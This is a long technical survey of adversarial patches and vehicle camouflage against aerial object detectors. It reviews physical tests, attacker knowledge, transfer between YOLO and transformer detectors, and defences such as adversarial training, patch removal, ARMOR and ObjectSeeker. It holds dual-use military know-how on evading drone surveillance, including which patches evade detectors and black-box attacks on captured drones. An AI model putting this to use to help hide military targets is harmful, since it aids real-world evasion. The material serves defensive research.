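Van Etten first pasted ten existing patterns, some from Thys and colleagues and some from the Dutch team, onto satellite images. A detector trained to find them scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The task was easy because the detector had trained on the same ten patterns.

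The next test used drone photographs taken from many heights and angles, in which a typical labelled object is about 34 pixels across. Van Etten computed 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38. But a separate detector, trained on ten of the patches and tested on all 24, found them with an average score of 0.68. Nineteen of the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles had been. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best and were the easiest to spot.

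Two black-and-white patches did much better. The vehicle detector scored 0.25 and 0.38 with them, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suspects the two patches looked too different from the ten training patches, which were mostly colourful. Judging by their names, two of those ten were grey as well, so colour may not be the whole explanation. A patch detector trained on published patterns could miss a new one, at least until the defender has collected examples of it.

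Many of these patches were partly transparent to make them less conspicuous. This is easy to do in an image file, but on a truck it would require a translucent film or a new print matched to the paint underneath.

### Printed decals and model vehicles in 2026

In the September 2026 study, Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from nearby can cover as many pixels as a real truck photographed from a drone, so each picture corresponds to a flying height. They took 24 pairs of photographs of two models, each pair from one position, with and without the decal. For 21 pairs, the equivalent flying height was within the 19 to 63 metres they had simulated. The detector found the vehicle in every picture from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

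The decal failed in all 21 attempts, and the researchers put the upper bound on its true success rate at 13.3%. At that rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row is about 5%, or (1 − 0.133)²¹. The success rate in their simulation was 12.1%, just below the bound, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the decal.

The bound is probably also too tight, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always succeeded or failed together, there would be only seven independent attempts, and the same calculation would give a bound of about 35%.

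The only success lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356, but it doesn't count because the position was too close, equivalent to a drone flying below the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues took the photographs indoors and on a driveway, and they ask readers not to cite the bound as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Camouflage papers from 2026 also relied on scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applied its pattern to a 1:18 factory model with a matte film. It reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors, a decline it attributes mainly to simulated scenes that did not match the real ones. Lou and colleagues tested stickers on an even smaller car.

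*VFACamou* (2026) describes a full-scale outdoor test on a person. The researchers printed their pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer with a drone. They say the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. In tests on image files, its scores varied widely by detector, from 40 out of 100 against YOLOv3 to 96 against two others.

The Australian and Californian footage is therefore still the most useful evidence for full-size vehicles seen from the air, though both teams attacked detectors that are now old. The 2026 papers show that methods have improved on small models and in simulators, but it is not yet known whether the improved methods would work on a painted truck seen from a real drone.

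### Pixels on the pattern

The hardest limit is the number of pixels that a pattern covers. For a camera looking straight down, the width of the pattern in pixels is approximately

$$n = \frac{f\,w}{h}$$

where *w* is the width of the pattern, *h* the height of the camera and *f* its focal length expressed in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with a view 84 degrees wide, similar to that of a common DJI drone, for which *f* is 711. Their two-metre decal is about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 pixels wide from 60. Over roughly that range, its success rate against the segmentation model used to compute it nearly vanished:

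| Simulated height, camera looking almost straight down | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres | 69% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 4% |

An ordinary cargo marking of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the effect that faded with distance came from the computed pattern. Against detectors, the decal was never much more effective than the ordinary marking, even at close range.

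The same formula applies to the Jeep test. If the drone in California had a similarly wide lens, the 1.2-metre sheet was about 43 pixels wide in its high-definition video from 100 feet and about 11 pixels wide from 400 feet. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the sheet would be four pixels wide.

Height alone doesn't determine whether a patch works, because a longer lens increases *f*. Zhang and colleagues expect patches to fail against surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet because they failed at 400 feet. But an aircraft at that height would need a long lens to see a truck clearly, and the same lens would also show more of the pattern on the truck's roof. The better argument for the defender is that the detector often needs less detail to find a vehicle than the attack needs to work. In the desert, the software could still draw a box around the Jeep from heights at which the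 pattern no longer registered.

No optimization method can restore detail that the camera didn't record. Better methods can avoid wasting effort on such detail by computing the pattern at the size expected in the image and blurring it during optimization. The attacker can also use a bigger pattern, up to the size of the roof, but the opponent chooses the camera and the distance.

### Angle, light and weather

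A flat sheet on a vehicle's roof looks half as long when the camera is 60 degrees from the vertical. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60. A better roof pattern won't fix this, because the loss comes from the viewing geometry. Camouflage over the whole vehicle helps because some painted surface faces the camera from every side, and recent methods give more weight to the difficult views. However, it requires painting the whole truck instead of sticking on a sheet.

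Light seems to matter less than height or angle, at least for flat patterns. The simulated decal succeeded in 11% to 17% of cases, depending on the time of day. On the Australian street, one car's ratio was 0.29 in sun and 0.20 in shade, while the other's was about 0.25 in both. Glare is a harder problem because it can replace the printed colours with white. Methods that model sunlight and shade separately from the paint have reduced this problem on small models, but they don't reveal which camera the opponent uses. Woo and Lee cite work by Wei and colleagues showing that differences in how cameras process an image can strongly affect an attack.

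Ink is easier to manage, because the attacker owns the printer and can measure its colours, but those colours are hard to keep constant in the field. A vehicle on a dirt road soon collects dust, and Hartnett and colleagues saw dust clouds from the Jeep alter the patch's colours in the footage.

Simulated weather moderately weakened the patches in Woo and Lee's image files. With weather added, the roof sheet reduced the detector's score by 64% rather than 73%, and the strips reduced it by 78% rather than 86%. The weather also lowered the detector's average precision on cars without patches from 56 to 34, so bad weather may help whoever is hiding, with or without a patch. The outdoor footage from Australia covers sun and shade but not rain, fog or snow, so these figures depend on how realistic the simulated weather is.

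Lian and colleagues argue that comparisons between physical attacks are often unfair because nobody can fully control outdoor conditions. Shrestha and colleagues cite this argument and for that reason ran their main tests in a simulator, where they could repeat the exact height, angle and light. But their simulator had no motion blur and only clear weather, and its vehicles had no dirt or wear unless someone modelled them.

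### Visibility to people

Most digital tests measure only the detector's output. In the field, a nearby soldier, a pilot watching the live picture or an analyst making a spot check may also see the vehicle, and a bright poster on its roof is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues point out that once the defender has discovered a particular pattern, training the software to recognize it is often trivial. A pattern that people notice could therefore soon stop working, even if it fools the detector well at first.

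Attempts to make patterns less conspicuous have had mixed results. The Dutch team's less colourful patch lost most of its advantage over noise, while Van Etten's black-and-white patches were among the most effective in that study. Image-editing methods match a vehicle to its surroundings better, but so far they have done so mostly in edited photographs.

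## How much must an attacker know about the opponent's detector?

The researchers who filmed full-size cars from the air in Australia and California attacked detectors that ran on their own computers, so they could read every parameter and run them as often as they liked. An army that wants to hide its trucks from an opponent's drones starts with much less access to the detector.

Published papers give that army general knowledge: how to compute a pattern, which score to lower and which colours to print. The rest concerns one particular target, and the papers cover it only if the opponent happens to use a public model:

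- The weights. With them, the attacker can calculate the exact gradient.
- The training data. Two models trained on the same images tend to make similar mistakes, so the data helps the attacker build a good substitute.
- The architecture, or layout of the network. It determines, for example, whether there is an objectness score to lower.
- The sensor: colour or infrared, and how fine its pixels are.
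- The preprocessing, meaning how the software resizes or filters an image before passing it to the detector. Resizing alone can defeat a patch.
- The update schedule. A pattern computed for this month's model may face a different one next month.

### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues measured what some of this knowledge is worth, using an image classifier instead of a detector. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny images, 32 pixels square, that each show one of ten things, such as a car, a dog or a ship. The network labelled 73% of the images correctly. The researchers then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which slightly changes every pixel of an image file:

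$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *L* the model's error and ε the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇ at each pixel. A rough substitute model can therefore be good enough, because it has to agree with the target on the direction for many of the pixels, but not on how much each pixel matters.

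The team ran the attack at five levels of knowledge. Where the attacker didn't know the architecture, they assumed a wrong guess.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

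An attacker who already had the training data and architecture gained only two points from the weights. The training data added two to five points and the architecture three to six, depending on what else the attacker knew. The team also heavily blurred the images used to train the least informed attacker's substitute model, to imitate a different camera, and the target's accuracy still fell to 20%.

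With ten equally common labels, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attack left the classifier close to useless. An attack this strong leaves little room for knowledge of the model to make a difference, so secrecy may protect a model more than these results suggest. A weaker attack, such as a sheet covering part of a roof, could depend much more on that knowledge.

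The attacker also knew a fair amount about the target. Its images apparently came from the same collection as the target's, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the substitute closely resembled the target. The attacker's wrong guess about architecture is reported as 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but an endnote describes the target as a three-layer network. The numbers probably refer to filters within a layer, so the attacker would have guessed a narrower network of the same kind. Real detectors differ from one another far more than these two networks did.

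The experiment also altered every pixel of an image file, which is impossible with paint. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses. In their desert test, even full knowledge of the detector did not help the attacker once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

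### Transfer between versions of YOLO

A patch made for one detector also works well against very similar detectors. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, pasted patches onto cars in drone photographs. A patch computed on the small version of YOLOv5 hid 78% of the cars that this model had detected without it. The patch hid 76% from another copy of the small version with different weights, and 69% and 79% from two copies of the large version. All four models were trained on the same images, so the attacker lacked only the weights and the exact size of the network.

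Transfer from one generation of YOLO to the next can be much worse. For a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, trained YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 further on the same photographs of flying drones. Quaranta then computed a patch against each and pasted it onto the drones, once as a single patch and once repeated like tiles over the whole drone. The table gives the fall in recall, the share of drones that the detector found, in percentage points:

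| Pattern | Against YOLOv5 | Against YOLOv8 | Against YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patch computed on YOLOv5 | 57 | 1 | 7 |
| Single patch computed on YOLOv8 | 6 | 59 | 2 |
| Single patch computed on YOLOv10 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Tiles computed on YOLOv5 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Tiles computed on YOLOv8 | 38 | 30 | 26 |
| Tiles computed on YOLOv10 | 39 | 31 | 34 |
| Tiles of random noise | 34 | 23 | 17 |

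The single patches did almost nothing to the other two models, even though all three had trained on the same photographs. Against models that Quaranta had not used to compute them, the tiles beat noise by only three to nine points. Most of their apparent transfer came from covering the drone with something unfamiliar, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found much more transfer. The team, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, computed 280 patches to hide people and tried each on 28 detectors, nearly all from the YOLO family. Many patches clearly weakened detectors with quite different architectures, and those computed on larger models generally transferred better. Full knowledge of the detector did not always help. Against one detector, YOLO-NAS, patches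 computed on most other groups of models worked better than patches computed on YOLO-NAS itself.

But the conditions favoured the attacker. Each patch was three quarters as wide as the shorter side of the box around the person. All 28 detectors also used public weights trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Bayer and colleagues cite work by Staff and colleagues suggesting that attacks transfer better between models whose training data overlap more.

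All the detectors were also sensitive to a plain mid-grey square. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training procedure, which often fills empty parts of an image with that shade, but they have not tested this. If they are right, models can share a weakness simply because engineers trained them the same way.

### Published patches on newer detectors

The easiest attack is to copy a finished pattern from a paper. Quaranta tried this with ten patches: five from the Dutch aircraft study, four from Thys and colleagues and one from Brown and colleagues. The three most effective all came from the Dutch study. The best lowered average precision by 23 points against one YOLOv5 model, but by only 2 to 10 points against the other five models. The original researchers had computed the patches to hide planes and people, so Quaranta was using them on a new object, a drone, and against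 new detectors.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept the object the same and varied the detector. It tested seven published patterns for hiding pedestrians, all computed on YOLOv2, on the clothes of simulated people seen from above. Against YOLOv2, the patterns succeeded between 40% and 69% of the time. Against the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, six of the seven left recall, the share of people detected, at 92% to 98%. The paper's own pattern, also computed on YOLOv2, lowered recall to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but recall stayed at 92% on YOLOv12, which came out in 2025.

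Similarly, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for image classifiers lowered the average precision of five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv11, by only about three to four points. With added image noise, the loss grew to between 16 and 21 points, but the comparison includes no result for noise alone, so the patch may have contributed little.

A finished pattern therefore seems to lose much of its value within a few generations of detectors, but the published method stays useful longer because a reader can rerun it on a newer detector.

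### Transfer between families of detectors

Most YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and combine the results layer by layer. Transformer detectors such as DETR compute how each part of the image relates to all the others. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks built for convolutional detectors are substantially less effective against transformers. It also describes attacks by Nazeri and colleagues that made faint changes to image files. These transferred easily between variants of DETR but far less well to Faster R-CNN.

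The evidence on whether patches transfer between detectors is contradictory, sometimes within one paper. Huang and colleagues report that patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, but another of their tables gives 79% for their own pattern, computed on YOLOv2, against the same type of detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions.

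Results with transformers are also mixed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, patches computed on a variant of DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches computed on YOLO models succeeded between 16% and 62% of the time against the DETR variant. Bayer and colleagues found that patches computed on RT-DETR, another transformer, transferred poorly. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025), a study with researchers from the Belgian and Dutch military academies, found that patches made for convolutional networks can fool transformers, but that success depends heavily on how the transformer was first trained.

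How well an attack works on an unfamiliar detector also depends on the method. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that changes to image files computed on YOLOv8 fooled three other detectors 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 16% for an older method. An attacker can also compute one pattern against several detectors at once, which *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes as a common technique.

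There is no standard transfer rate that military planners can rely on. An army can try its pattern on every detector it can download, and good results across very different ones are encouraging. But it won't know whether the pattern works on the opponent's model until it tests that model or sees how the opponent's drones behave.

### A different camera

The Dutch research organisation TNO has tested how an attack performs when the attacker is wrong about which sensor the opponent uses. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used a public collection of videos of nine vehicles, most of them Soviet military types, filmed from at least one kilometre away. They trained separate YOLOv3 detectors for daylight video, daytime infrared and night-time infrared. Their attack was a faint pattern laid over the whole image,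 so an attacker would have to break into the camera feed to use it. The experiment isolates the effect of the sensor but provides little evidence about patterns painted on vehicles.

The table shows how much each pattern lowered average precision, in percent:

| Pattern computed for | Daylight video | Daytime infrared | Night-time infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight video | 75 | 7 | 2 |
| Daytime infrared | 29 | 97 | 39 |
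| Night-time infrared | 18 | 42 | 87 |

The patterns worked on vehicles not used to compute them, and a similar pattern worked at new distances. The patterns mostly failed on another camera or at another time of day, even though the detector's architecture was the same. A pattern with randomly shuffled pixels lowered precision by 16% in daytime infrared, so computing the patterns probably did not contribute to the weakest results in the table. Van Lier and colleagues did not test other families of detectors.

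Resolution can cause the same problem within ordinary colour video. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* notes that patches computed on low-resolution images usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. This favours an attacker who knows which drone the opponent flies. The drone's camera is easier to identify than the detector's weights, at least when the drone or its parts are commercial products.

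### Shared public models

Attackers could guess what detector an opponent uses much more easily if armies build on the same public detectors and datasets. Training a good detector from scratch takes many labelled images, so engineers usually start from public weights and train them further on their own pictures. Defence researchers do this too. Van Lier and colleagues started from YOLOv3 weights trained on COCO, and RAND's desert test used Faster R-CNN. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), also at TNO, warn that the widespread use of open datasets and pretrained models makes poisoning a greater danger for military AI. Reusing public models also helps attackers evade detection, because they can download the model the opponent probably started from.

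It is less clear how much this knowledge helps. Quaranta's three detectors all began as public models and finished their training on the same photographs, but the single patches still failed to transfer between them. An attacker may therefore need to know more than that an opponent uses "some version of YOLO". The study of drone photographs from 2023 suggests that the exact version may be enough, but the substitute in that study had the same training images as the target. An army that trains its detector further on secret images would probably be harder to attack, though none of these studies measures by how much.

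Research models are also weak evidence of which detectors combat drones use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes image recognition in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, though neither side was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. One Russian drone reportedly carried a Jetson, a small commercial computer that can run most public detectors. An expert quoted in the report says that Ukraine's AI capabilities come from the commercial sector, open source and available technologies. This fits the idea of shared models, but the report doesn't name the detector in any drone. It therefore can't show whether drones at the front use YOLO or a model derived from it, which is the evidence needed to argue that public models create a common weakness.

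Some of these drones may not depend on a detector when they attack. The Institute describes machine vision that memorises an image of a target, usually one a human operator has chosen, and then follows that target. Huang and colleagues tested one tracker that works similarly, by matching a stored image, and their pattern raised its failure rate only from 4.6% to 6.2%. A pattern that hides a truck from a search drone may do nothing once an operator has pointed an attack drone at the truck.

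### Captured drones

A drone that crashes behind enemy lines may still have its detector on board. Van Lier and colleagues write that an opponent could gain full knowledge of a model through reverse engineering of captured hardware, theft over computer networks, or insiders at partner organisations. They consider these methods generally unlikely to succeed because military systems have encryption, access controls and physical protection. Cheap drones that an army expects to lose in large numbers probably have less of this protection. The Institute for the Study of War lists parts of the Russian drone, such as its camera and computer, but doesn't report that anyone recovered a working model from one.

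An attacker might not need the detector's weights. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a detector's output scores. It repeatedly changes the patch's colours, position and size and keeps the changes that lower the score. The paper reports strong results against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and somewhat weaker ones against a transformer. In principle, an attacker could use this method on a captured drone that still ran and reported its scores, but not on one parked at the opponent's airfield, because they would have no way to send it thousands of test images.

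### Secrecy as protection

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect model parameters and training data first. They acknowledge that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their experiment, and that secrecy has drawbacks to weigh against its benefits. The studies of detectors partly support the advice. Hiding only the weights gave little protection when the attacker knew the YOLO version and had the training images. Hiding the version and the camera type seems at least as useful, since single patches and image overlays lost most of their effect when the attacker got those wrong.

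Secrecy can also fail without the owner noticing. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a reserve of "shelved" models. The army splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part, and replaces the one in service if it suspects theft. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under a black-box attack was 10% to 12%. A single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate under the same attack and 8% accurate if the attacker had its weights, so the reserve raised accuracy by two to four percentage points after a theft but lowered it by six to eight points if no theft occurred. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before classification made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but it lowered the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

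Updating the detector frequently may be an easier way to make stolen knowledge of it outdated. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that distributing it as software takes hours. Repainting a fleet of trucks with a new adversarial pattern would take longer, and the attacker would first have to find out that the detector had changed.

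## What does the same research teach about hardening a detector?

An army can use the published methods for computing patches to attack its own detector, measure how much each patch degrades detection, and look for a remedy before an opponent uses a patch against it. Researchers have tried four main remedies: training the detector on attacked images, finding and removing the patch, hiding parts of the image in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee, and comparing results across image sizes, video frames and sensors.

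### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers show the detector attacked images together with the correct boxes and labels. The usual formula has a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- *f* is the detector and θ its parameters.
- *x* is a training image and *y* the correct boxes and labels.
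- δ is the attacker's change, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as any pattern that fits on a car roof.
- *L* is the detector's error, and 𝔼 is the average over the training images.

The attacker solves the inner maximization by searching for the patch that most damages a fixed detector. The defender then holds that patch fixed and solves the outer minimization, adjusting the detector's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so engineers compute a patch, train the detector on it, and repeat with a new patch computed against the hardened detector.

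Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, hardened YOLOv10 five times in this way, using patches that hide people. Each person in the training images had a one-in-four chance of carrying a patch. If patches are too common in training, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and raise false alarms.

The hardened detectors were almost as accurate on clean images as before, with an average precision of 58 or 59 compared with 59. Hardening them took more computation. Each patch took about 3.5 hours on a fast graphics card, and each round required another 100 passes through the training images.

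Adversarial training protected the detectors only partly. When each detector trained on just the latest patch, the patches lowered average precision by 10 points more than plain grey squares did, averaged over all pairings of detectors and patches. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set helped, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough. Keeping them also tended to make later patches more damaging to 21 unhardened detectors, so an attacker could harden a detector just to produce more damaging patches.

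### Thirteen broken defenses

A hardened detector may resist old patches only because nobody has designed a new one for it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports adaptive attacks that used well-known techniques to get past all thirteen defenses selected from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all these defenses had already run adaptive attacks of their own.

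One of the thirteen was an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer. Its developers, Pang and colleagues, had trained the networks to differ from one another so that a single change to an image would be less likely to fool them all. They reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr's team kept improving the attack:

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As the developers ran it, with 10 steps | 48% |
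| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack | 0% |

The ensemble by Pang and colleagues had looked strong mainly because the original attack stopped too early. Another ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 57% to under 5% after researchers testing it removed a numerically unstable calculation that had probably been spoiling the gradients. In their 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues still cite Pang's ensemble as support for combining models to defend against adversarial attacks.

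These results show that a developer's own adaptive test can be far too weak. They don't prove that defenses against patches will fail in the same way, because the attacks made small changes to whole image files and most of the targets were image classifiers. A printed patch gives an attacker much less freedom.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defense it targets. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on this task in *AutoAdvExBench*. One agent broke 13% of the real published defenses, and a stronger language model broke 21%. Models have improved greatly since March 2025, so current ones can probably break more. Defenders can use the same agents to test their own defenses.

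### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. A separate program marks the pixels that look like a patch and blacks them out or fills them in.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine defenses that offer no formal guarantee, most of which work this way. They used 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors, with people as the objects to find. These are four of the results:

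| Defense | How it finds a patch | Average precision, mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 | |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 61 | 21 |
| PAD | Regions that differ from the rest of the scene | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained on patches | 76 | 47 |
| NutNet | Regions unlike those in ordinary images | 77 | 56 |

The team then designed adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC. A smoother patch could also beat another defense, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels. PAD was barely affected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the large model inside PAD, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. That isn't very reassuring, because several of the thirteen broken defenses had also seemed strong while their gradients were hard to use.

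Two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi, seem to have held up for a better reason. They look for properties that patches generally need, such as unusually strong responses inside the detector, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But both defenses protected the detector less to begin with, scoring 57 and 59 in average precision.

PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and a drone filming at 30 frames per second records 900 frames in that time. NutNet was among the fastest defenses. With printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and performed worse than several other defenses.

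Patches that looked like natural pictures got past most of the defenses, and SAC made no difference against one such type. But undefended detectors scored 71 to 73 against natural-looking patches, compared with 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous types. An attacker who chooses an inconspicuous patch to avoid these defenses therefore lowers the detector's score much less than a conspicuous patch would against an undefended detector.

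Zheng and colleagues also retrained three of the defenses on their new collection of patches. SAC's score on a pattern outside the collection rose from 4 to 71, while another defense's rose only from 18 to 22. A large public collection of attacks can therefore help defend against new patterns, though not reliably.

### A repair step for drones

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 patches against drone detectors published a defense the following year. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) treat a patch as an obstruction and try to restore the vehicle beneath it. They covered parts of vehicles in drone photographs with ordinary textures and trained a small network to reconstruct the original photographs. The training used no adversarial patches, and the network can run in front of any detector without changes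 to either.

Averaged over seven detectors, patches with a computed pattern hid 84% of vehicles without the defense and 59% with it. The defense added about 4% to processing time. Plain grey patches of the same size hid 53% of vehicles without the defense. The defense therefore removed most of the computed pattern's advantage, but the patched vehicles were still about as hard to find as if they had been partly covered in plain grey.

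The physical test used toy cars at 1:50 scale and produced example pictures but no success rate. Pathak and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the repair network itself. An attacker with a copy of that network could include it in the gradient computation. The researchers also expect patterns unlike their training textures to get through.

### ARMOR

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study from August 2026, harden the detector itself and assume that the defender has only a few hundred labelled images of the area. Their main data are 843 images of the Australian street from the tests by Du and colleagues, with 780 for training and 63 for testing. They started from a YOLOv3 model already trained to find cars from above, and trained it further in three stages:

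1. They trained it on the street images in the ordinary way.
2. They blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels in the middle of every car.
3. They mixed the blacked-out images with the original ones.

The black background makes the detector rely on the car instead of its surroundings, and the random patch trains it to recognize a car even with something on the roof. In the min-max formula, ARMOR uses random noise in place of the inner maximum, which takes a lot of computation to find. After the second stage, the detector raised many false alarms, probably because it had learned to report anything that wasn't black, but the third stage corrected this.

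The team tested two kinds of computed patch. The attacker behind the transferred patch has the original YOLOv3 model and the defender's training images but knows nothing about the defense. The attacker behind the adaptive patch has the hardened detector as well. The table gives the average confidence for cars, including those in a second set of 541 drone images of a car park:

| Images and patch | Original detector | Ordinary further training | ARMOR |
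|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transferred patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, adaptive patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, transferred patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, adaptive patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

ARMOR lowered confidence on clean images by 0.04 but kept it above the usual threshold of 0.5 in every row. Printed sheets on car roofs gave similar results to the transferred patches in image files, with confidence at 0.38 after ordinary further training and 0.75 with ARMOR. The team did not print an adaptive patch.

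The researchers tried five variations of the adaptive attack on the street images. The strongest started from random colours instead of the transferred patch and lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, so the detector would probably miss many cars. They seem to have tested each change separately, and combining them might work even better.

Comparing confidence scores may also exaggerate ARMOR's practical advantage. Under the adaptive patch, the detector with ordinary further training gave the cars a confidence of only 0.14, but its average precision was 95 out of 100, compared with 97 for ARMOR. It must have ranked nearly all the cars above nearly everything else, so with a much lower threshold it would have found most of them with few false alarms. That may work only because the test images show the same street from the same camera as the training images. Over unfamiliar terrain, such a low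 threshold would probably cause many more false alarms.

The other defenses, including PAD, kept confidence at only 0.14 to 0.30 under the adaptive patch. Their test was also easier, because the team had computed the patch against the underlying detector, not the added defense. PAD's good results with people at ground level did not carry over to cars seen from above.

ARMOR needs no extra labels and adds no processing time once the detector is in use, but it has trouble with fast vehicles. The team filmed palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors to produce motion blur. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary further training. With a transferred patch, ARMOR's confidence was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. To get this protection, an army that mostly looks for moving trucks would have to accept much lower confidence on every truck without a patch.

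The two defenses for aerial images suit different users:

| | Pathak and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image, before detection | The detector's parameters |
| New labelled images of the area | None | Several hundred |
| Extra processing time in use | About 4% | None |
| Result with patches not aimed at the defense | Share of vehicles hidden falls from 84% to 59% | Confidence 0.73 instead of 0.36 |
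| Result with adaptive patches | Not tested | Confidence 0.62, or 0.48 at worst |
| Physical test | Toy cars | Car roofs and model cars |

The figures come from different measures and images, so they don't show which defense is stronger. The evidence for ARMOR is better because its developers attacked it directly. The repair network may still be the only choice for an army that bought a detector it can't retrain.

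Another defense, *AdROD* (2026), was developed for self-driving cars and uses one network to generate an ensemble of detectors. It withstood two kinds of adaptive attack in its developers' tests. But attacks became weaker as they imitated more of the ensemble, although closer imitation should normally help an attacker. The attacks may have been poorly optimized, in which case a better attack could exist.

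### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, obtain such a proof by hiding half of the image at a time:

1. The software draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse.
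3. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one half-image without it, in which the attacker has no influence.
4. The software combines the boxes from all the half-images with those from the full image and removes duplicates.

An attacker could try to exploit the last step by creating a false box that makes the software discard a good one as a duplicate. The proof allows for this. Let *b* be the true box, *m* a box found in a half-image without the patch, and τ the share of *m* that another box must cover before the software discards *m*. The object is certified if

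$$\frac{\tau\,|m| - |m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

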